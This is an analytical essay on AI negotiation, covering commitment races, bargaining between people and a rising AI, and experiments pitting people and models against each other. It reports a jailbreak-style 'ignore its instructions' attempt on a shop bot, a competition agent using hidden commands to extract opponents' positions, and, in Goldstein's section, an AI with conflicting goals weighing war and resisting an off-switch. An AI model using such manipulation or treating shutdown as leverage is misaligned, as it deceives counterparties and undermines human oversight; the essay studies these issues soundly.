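Suppose a firm sells the same kind of job through an AI, and the lowest price it will agree to varies from one conversation to the next. Any price from 230 to 290 is equally likely. A client who talks to it once pays 260 on average. If each conversation costs him c in time and trouble, he should start again whenever the price is above a limit z, at which the expected saving from another try just covers its cost. The chance that the next price is below z is (z − 230)/60, and the average saving in that case is (z − 230)/2, so

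(z − 230)²/120 = c.

| Cost of a conversation | Highest price he accepts | Average price he pays | Average number of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 264.6 | 247.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 241.0 | 235.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 233.5 | 231.7 | 17.3 |

When a buyer can easily start new conversations with an AI seller, he pays almost the lowest price it would ever agree to, even if he is impatient and has no other supplier. He gains only because the AI's price varies between conversations. If code rejects every offer under 260, he cannot pay less than 260 however often he tries.

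In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run a simulated business for a year, a supplier has the same hidden lowest price every time the talks reopen. That limit can be no higher than the best price a buyer has ever got, so a good buyer starts the next talks at or below that price. Each session has a cost, so reopening the talks is not always worthwhile.

Real haggling bots can offer different people different prices and still refuse some demands. TechRadar's *I tried to bully an AI chatbot* reports that when staff negotiated with Nibble over a mattress, the mattress reviewers got much lower prices than their colleagues, perhaps because they knew what to aim for. When another writer told the bot to ignore its instructions and sell him a mattress for £2.50, it refused and eventually ended the chat. A customer who had used such a bot told Fortune (2024) that he expected people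 to share guides to getting the best price. With a good guide, a customer might not need to restart the chat.

The firm can make customers log in and hold them to earlier quotes, or it can quote everyone the same price and refuse to haggle. The single price is the stronger commitment, but a firm that uses it has little need for an AI that can negotiate.

If a freelancer bargains through an AI, the firm could practise thousands of times on a copy of the model before the real talks begin, whereas it cannot copy the freelancer.

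### Binding oneself before thinking

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo worries about AIs that would be too good at committing themselves. His argument in *The Commitment Races problem* goes roughly like this:

1. Some agents choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. They give in to a credible threat when that is cheaper than resisting, and they make threats when they expect others to give in.
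2. Among such agents, whoever binds itself first gets most of the gain, because the others adapt to it.
3. Being first is not a matter of clock time. An agent that keeps thinking may work out what the other has committed to, and it will then adapt.
4. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it has thought much, although they would all do better if they all thought for longer.
5. Commitments made in such haste can conflict, and if neither side can retreat, both carry out their threats.

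Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each decided to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One measures fairness by Nash's solution and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In the earlier case of a price cap of 260, the freelancer's AI would insist on 50 and the client's on 62.5, so their demands would total 112.5 out of 100 even though each asks only for what it thinks is fair.

Bargainers who commit at the same moment also clash in older models. Kokotajlo adds a reason why bargainers who could wait would choose not to. He argues that even if clever agents saw the clash coming, each would still commit sooner than is good for all of them. People seldom end up in such fights, but he thinks AIs might, because they could bind themselves by changing their own code and might have less to fear from retaliation. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

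Someone who binds himself to demanding 99 out of 100 gets nothing from people who refuse insulting offers, so an agent that expects to meet many such people has no reason to hurry to commit. Refusing is less useful against an opponent that has already bound itself, because that opponent can no longer change its demand.

### Refusing some of the time

If two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, refusing every unfair demand wastes the whole surplus. A milder policy is to refuse such demands only some of the time. Suppose the freelancer's AI treats 50 as the client's fair share, and the client's AI asks for 62.5. If the freelancer's AI accepts with a probability just under 80%, the client expects slightly less than 50, so he gains nothing by asking for more than 50. They still reach a deal almost four times in five. The policy discourages the client only if he knows about it before making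 his demand.

The April 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* applies a similar idea to commitments between artificial superintelligences (ASIs). Each side chooses its claim before looking at the other's. If the claims overlap, each side destroys any of the other's holdings above what its own claim left, plus another half a point for every point by which it ends up short of its own claim. If both claim 51 out of 100, both end up with 47. Without the extra penalty, a side could claim 70 at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30.

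Under this rule, the loss is small for small misjudgements but grows quickly. Two claims of 60 would leave each side with 20, and two claims of 66.7 would leave nothing. The AIs that disagreed about fairness would get 25 and 37.5 and destroy the remaining 37.5. The essay's argument depends on superintelligent agents guessing each other's claims well.

Its author first thought that this also removed the need to hurry, since an agent only has to avoid looking at the other side until it has decided. Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an opponent has bound itself to an extreme demand without considering how others would respond. An agent that refuses loses its share and cannot discourage the opponent, so it would do better to give in. But if agents give in to such opponents, thoughtless commitment is rewarded, and the race to commit may return. The author now claims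 only that graduated penalties can keep a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

A reader answered that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become unbending. This is like refusing a manager whose directors have sent him with instructions he cannot change. He cannot respond to a refusal, but the directors can, and if everyone refuses, they will stop sending managers like him. The essay's author accepted that this might be the better argument but was not sure that it leads to fair outcomes. The reader's argument assumes that whoever creates an unbending agent can foresee the refusals.

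### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

An AI whose power is growing has a reason to put off a deal. Goldstein argues that, for AIs of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours, this growth can also make people unwilling to accept one. The argument uses a model in which two sides either share resources or fight over them, and fighting destroys some of the resources.

Suppose people and an AI are dividing a pot of 100 in each of two periods. A war at the start would decide who gets both pots and would destroy 20 of each. The AI has a 10% chance of winning now but would have a 90% chance in the second period. If people fight now, they expect 0.9 × 80, or 72, in each period, which is 144 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI will demand at least 72 in the second period, because it could then expect that much from fighting. People can get at most 100 now and 28 later,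 which is 128, so they would rather fight. Both sides would be better off if the AI could promise people 50 in the second period, but it has no way to commit itself to keeping that promise once it is stronger.

If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 30% to 70%, people would expect 112 from fighting and could get up to 144 from peace, so they could reach a deal without any promise. The argument therefore depends on a large, fast shift in power. Goldstein thinks AI could produce one, because new abilities may appear suddenly and AIs may help improve themselves.

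Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein also points out that human enemies limit their wars by respecting obvious lines, such as coasts and the ban on nuclear weapons. An AI with no cities or civilians might not share enough of these lines with us. This worry seems weaker for language models, which learn human conventions from human writing, but they could know a convention without having a reason to keep it.

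### Shops today and far more capable systems

When a customer haggles with a shop's AI today, the shop has the firmer commitment if code or a published price sets its limit, because the customer cannot argue the limit down and one lost sale hardly matters to the shop. A printed price tag would give the shop the same commitment. If a language model decides how low to go, the customer has the advantage, because he can remember offers, compare them and start the negotiation again. The firm can regain the advantage whenever it chooses by moving the decision into code.

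A far more capable system would probably not reveal its lowest price or give way to flattery, and it could keep to the same position in millions of conversations. A person could see from its record that it never gives way, even if she could not read its code. She has no comparable record, so the system would have a large advantage in making credible commitments. Her main protection would be a real willingness to walk away from bad terms, but this would help only if the system knew about it and needed her agreement.

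Such a system would be in a weaker bargaining position with its own developers than with everyone else, because it cannot make a binding commitment to them as long as they can rewrite it.

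## What AI negotiators have won so far

Bargainers gain little from a strong position if they don't use it. People in Ochs and Roth's experiment kept offering nearly even splits when, in theory, they could have asked for far more, and AI models tested against people have mostly done the same.

### Three rounds against GPT-5.4

In March 2026, Fu and colleagues had 78 students in Osaka play the three-round game described earlier, with discount factors of 0.6 for the first proposer and 0.4 for the other side. The equilibrium first offer was 16 points out of 100. One group of 26 students bargained with each other, and another 26 knowingly bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Everyone played ten games, taking the strong or weak role at random, and earned 40 yen for each point they scored in one of them. The model's instructions contained only the rules and a request to earn as many points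 as possible.

A third group also faced GPT-5.4, but the AI's points could end up with another participant.

| | People against people | People against GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People who accepted first offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average points of people who went first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
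| Average points of people who went second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other. When GPT-5.4 went first in the second group, it offered 40 in 128 of 130 games. It was therefore asking for 60, while the equilibrium would have given it 84.

The model could work out the equilibrium argument. When Fu and colleagues asked it 260 more times for an opening offer and its reasons, it offered 40 in three quarters of the trials and 16 in a tenth. In one answer it calculated that the other side should accept any offer of 17 or more, but offered 40 "to make acceptance attractive while keeping a strong share for myself".

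That may have been good judgement. People accepted about 86% of its offers, and those who refused offered it about 19 in the next round, worth 11.6 to it after discounting, so it could expect about 53 points. Offering 30 would have done better only if at least 71% of people had accepted, and nobody knows whether that many would have.

### An AI that refuses bad offers

GPT-5.4 also turned down offers that it should have taken. Fu and colleagues asked it 100 times how it would respond to each possible first offer. It accepted an offer of 30 only 62% of the time. When it refused, it usually proposed to keep 40 in the next round, which was worth 16 to it after discounting. In the games against people, its counter-offer was worth less to it than the offer it had refused in 40 of 41 cases. Ochs and Roth's participants usually did the same.

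GPT-5.4 lost points each time it refused in this way, but the refusals limited what a person could get from it. Suppose a person who goes first knows how often GPT-5.4 accepts, and that after a refusal it will offer him 60, which is worth 36 to him now.

| Offer to GPT-5.4 | Chance that it accepts | First proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
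| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

A person bargaining against GPT-5.4 does best by offering it between 34 and 38 points, which is close to what people offered on average. GPT-5.4 can then expect about 37 points from the weak role, more than twice its equilibrium share of 16. Robert Frank argued that people who are known to take offence benefit in the same way. The model did not plan this, since it remembered nothing from one game to the next, but the people facing it could remember and adjust their offers.

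Averaged over both roles, people earned 46.5 points a game against GPT-5.4 and 44.7 against each other. The gain came from games in which they played the strong role, where the difference is statistically clear. The experiment shows how a person and a model use the same position, and how people treat an AI. It does not show what an AI would gain by being more patient than a person, because the discount factors were tied to the roles and each side played both.

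### When a person gets the AI's points

In the third group, a participant's pay depended on his own points only half the time. Otherwise he was paid what GPT-5.4 had earned in the same role against someone else. Refusing the AI's offer could therefore reduce another student's pay.

This did not make people's own offers more generous, but they almost stopped refusing offers, rejecting only 3 of the 126 first offers below 50. Participants also lost less by refusing, since their own points now counted only half the time, so self-interest is an unlikely explanation. The higher acceptance rate raises the first-round earnings of a model that always offers 40 from about 52 points to 59.

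Most commercial agents bargain on someone's behalf, so the third group is closer to the situation of a customer haggling with a shop's AI. But the customer may feel less concern for a company than for a fellow student. Each group also had only 26 people, who played with one pair of discount factors.

Fu and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found that people refuse disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers adjust their counter-offers less when an algorithm names the price, because they assume that the algorithm is better informed. These smaller adjustments would help a firm whose AI makes the first offer, but the refusals would hurt it if the offer was low.

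### The cost of being taken for an AI

How people treat an AI is hard to separate from how the AI behaves. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the first by labelling each opponent "Human" or "AI" on screen while people made every decision. The experiment involved 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players did not know their own label, so it could not change how they played.

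In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less, £0.725 a round against £0.879 for the other players. Other players offered them about 0.7 points less at the start and left them out of more agreements. Roughly 70% of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. They earned less even when all three players signed.

The gap was £0.160 a round in groups told that the AI acted on its own and £0.148 in groups told that it acted on behalf of a person, and the researchers could not tell whether the description mattered. This fits the Osaka result, where knowing that a person might benefit didn't raise people's offers. A freelancer who sends an AI to bargain may therefore get worse offers than if she went herself, however well the AI negotiates.

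The other two players could make a deal without the labelled player, a risk that a single buyer or seller does not face. The gap in three-player agreements suggests that people would also offer an AI less when it is the only possible partner, as the students in Osaka did.

### Suppliers run by AI

The clearest case of an AI outbargaining a human comes from Chen and Huang's *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), a study of supply contracts. As Fu and colleagues summarise it, people playing retailers negotiated a wholesale price and quantity with suppliers run by a language model. In most conditions, the results resembled those between two people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus.

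The retailer's risk cannot fully explain the AI supplier's advantage, since a human supplier would benefit from it too. The ban on free conversation may matter more. A person who can only send numbers cannot plead, joke or complain, while the restriction does not weaken a model that holds its price. This is a guess, and the result does not show that an AI supplier would keep its advantage over an experienced buyer.

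### The same game, played separately

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI that bargained separately. The 216 participants played in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and the other colours had private values between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades, and kept whatever value they gained.

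The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of language models, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with groups of copies of a purpose-built "Bayesian" program. The program estimates what the chips are worth to the other players, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and updates its estimates after every response.

In the version with three colours, people realised 59% of the largest possible surplus and GPT-4o 62%. The Bayesian programs reached 74% to 80% across the three versions, and Gemini stayed below half. But GPT-4o achieved its result by being generous, often offering more chips than it asked for, while people tended to propose one-for-one trades.

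A player in a group of copies loses little by being generous, because each copy receives what another gives away. GPT-4o might have done much worse against a person who noticed its generosity. The Bayesian programs might also do worse against people, because they assume that the other side accepts any trade that leaves it better off, which is true of their copies but not of people who refuse unfair terms. Since each group contained only one kind of player, the study measures how well each kind finds gains from trade and gives little evidence about how a person and an AI would divide them. Both language models date from 2024, and Qian and colleagues ran them with simple instructions.

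### Stronger agents against weaker ones

When AI agents bargain for both sides, the better model tends to get more. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of its employees, after Claude briefly interviewed each of them about what they wanted. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that in the real market the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking the employees to approve any. All these agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model.

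Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, as an agent instead of Opus. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20.

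Some of the raw averages exaggerate the effect. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That difference is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimates for the same item, so part of it probably comes from which items sold. Anthropic notes that its estimates may also be somewhat high, because the stronger agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

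Two sales show how the gap could arise. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The Opus agent also got more for a lab-grown ruby by opening at a higher price and finding rival buyers. It asked for $60 and let several buyers bid the price up to $65, while the Haiku agent asked for $40 and came down to $35.

The people with the weaker agents did not seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike can't tell that a better agent would have got $65. Participants rated the two models' deals 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance.

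The advantage of having a stronger AI agent varies across studies. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes simulated retail deals in which buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more than when the agents were evenly matched, and sellers with a weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. Agents also broke their instructions. One agreed to pay $900 for a phone when its buyer wanted to spend $500.

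### A larger surplus and a larger share of it

A stronger agent might also help the weaker side, if it finds better deals for both. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, with more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or agreed on a shared budget. The researchers measured each model's ability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

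More capable agents increased the total gain and also took more from weaker opponents. Suppose two weak agents would each get 40 out of a possible 100. A stronger opponent might raise the total to 90 but keep 55, leaving the weaker agent with 35. Zhang and colleagues find that play among current leading models has already shifted from fair to exploitative. Differences in ability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in the other two games. Giving a model more computing time to reason did not reliably improve its results.

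Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluded instead that better models do not negotiate better. Their buyer and seller bargained over a house that the seller would sell for $225,000 or more and the buyer would buy for $235,000 or less. People in an earlier study had typically settled at $230,000, which split the surplus evenly. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the typical price was $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus, and the sellers often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, came closest to the human result at $228,500.

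Shah and colleagues provide weak evidence against a link between ability and bargaining success. They tested four small OpenAI models, none of them the strongest of its time. Each model bargained only with a copy of itself, so the study didn't test whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one. A price of $225,000 means that the model bargains better as a buyer than as a seller.

Liang and Xu's results, also from talks between AI agents, make the advantage of ability less certain, because which company built a model was a more reliable predictor of its gains than the model's rank was. Ability helps on average in Zhang and colleagues' games, but how a company trains its models may matter as much in a particular negotiation.

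### What instructions can do

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. All the negotiators used GPT-4o-mini, which removed differences between models. They played about 120,000 negotiations against each other, some over a single price and others over several terms, such as those of a lease or a job offer.

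Agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often than agents with assertive instructions, but gained less from the deals they made. If a friendly agent closes 90% of its talks with a gain of 45, and an assertive one closes 70% with a gain of 55, the friendly agent averages 40.5 per negotiation and the assertive one 38.5. Friendly agents did gain more overall in the negotiations over several terms.

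The agent with the best combined score prepared thoroughly, following instructions to work out its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before it started. It reached a deal in 81% of its talks and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors. The agent that took the most for itself used hidden commands that made its opponents reveal their positions, so its success is not evidence about honest bargaining.

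In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on whether items sold or on the price, once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. One likely reason is that a brief request such as "negotiate hard" gives a model less guidance than the detailed plans people wrote for the competition.

Vaccaro and colleagues also ran 1,550 negotiations between 259 people and the competition's agents. They report that the people and the AI agents rated the experience similarly, but they don't report which side got the better deals.

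### Skill and position

These results mostly measure skills such as opening well, reading the other side and knowing when to give way, and an agent that is good at one may not be good at another. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not use this knowledge to trade one concession for another. The paper attributes the results more to opening offers and a readiness to accommodate the other side than to this knowledge. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 models, those that nearly always closed a deal when one was possible still differed widely in how much surplus they captured, with scores from 0.52 to 0.69. Every model captured less when its opponent's messages gave away useful information.

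| Study | Who bargained | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | People and GPT-5.4 | Use of a given position, and treatment of an AI |
| Godazgar and colleagues | People, some labelled AI | Treatment of an AI only |
| Chen and Huang | Human retailers and AI suppliers | Skill and treatment of an AI, in deals with different risks |
| Qian and colleagues | People and AI in separate groups | Skill at finding gains |
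| Anthropic | Stronger and weaker Claude models | Skill, including the choice of trading partners |
| Zhang and colleagues | More than 30 models | Skill |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | One model with different instructions | Effect of instructions on skill |
| Shah and colleagues | Models and their own copies | Skill, and response to alternatives and time pressure |
| Liang and Xu | Nine models | Skill and response to announced patience |

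Only the last two studies in the table deliberately varied the agents' patience or alternatives, and their results conflict. Shah and colleagues told one or both sides that they had a good or poor alternative, and much or little time. When the agents also had details about the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano's was never below $233,800. The price therefore depended on the model and hardly at all on which side had the stronger position. Under the outside option principle, an agent may ignore a poor alternative, but time pressure should still have affected the price.

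In Liang and Xu's talks, by contrast, announced patience affected the split more than anything else. Their agents may have responded because some of the models were stronger, or because the agents had exact discount factors, whereas Shah and colleagues described the pressure in words.

No study in the table gives an AI a better bargaining position than a person and measures what the AI gains from it. For example, none lets an AI answer within seconds while a person loses a day with every refusal, or lets it bargain with twenty sellers at once while each seller has only one buyer. The nearest evidence on commitment comes from the experiments with stubborn computers, but people in those experiments did not know whether they were facing one. A shop's customer usually knows they are dealing with an AI and can ask it questions.

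The tests against people have also used small sums and general-purpose models. The students in Osaka took home 2,324 yen on average, and GPT-5.4 received no advice on how to bargain. None of the later studies repeats the test with a newer model, or with one that its owner has prepared to bargain. None of these researchers has tested against people the kind of search that Wang and colleagues used against AI bargainers.
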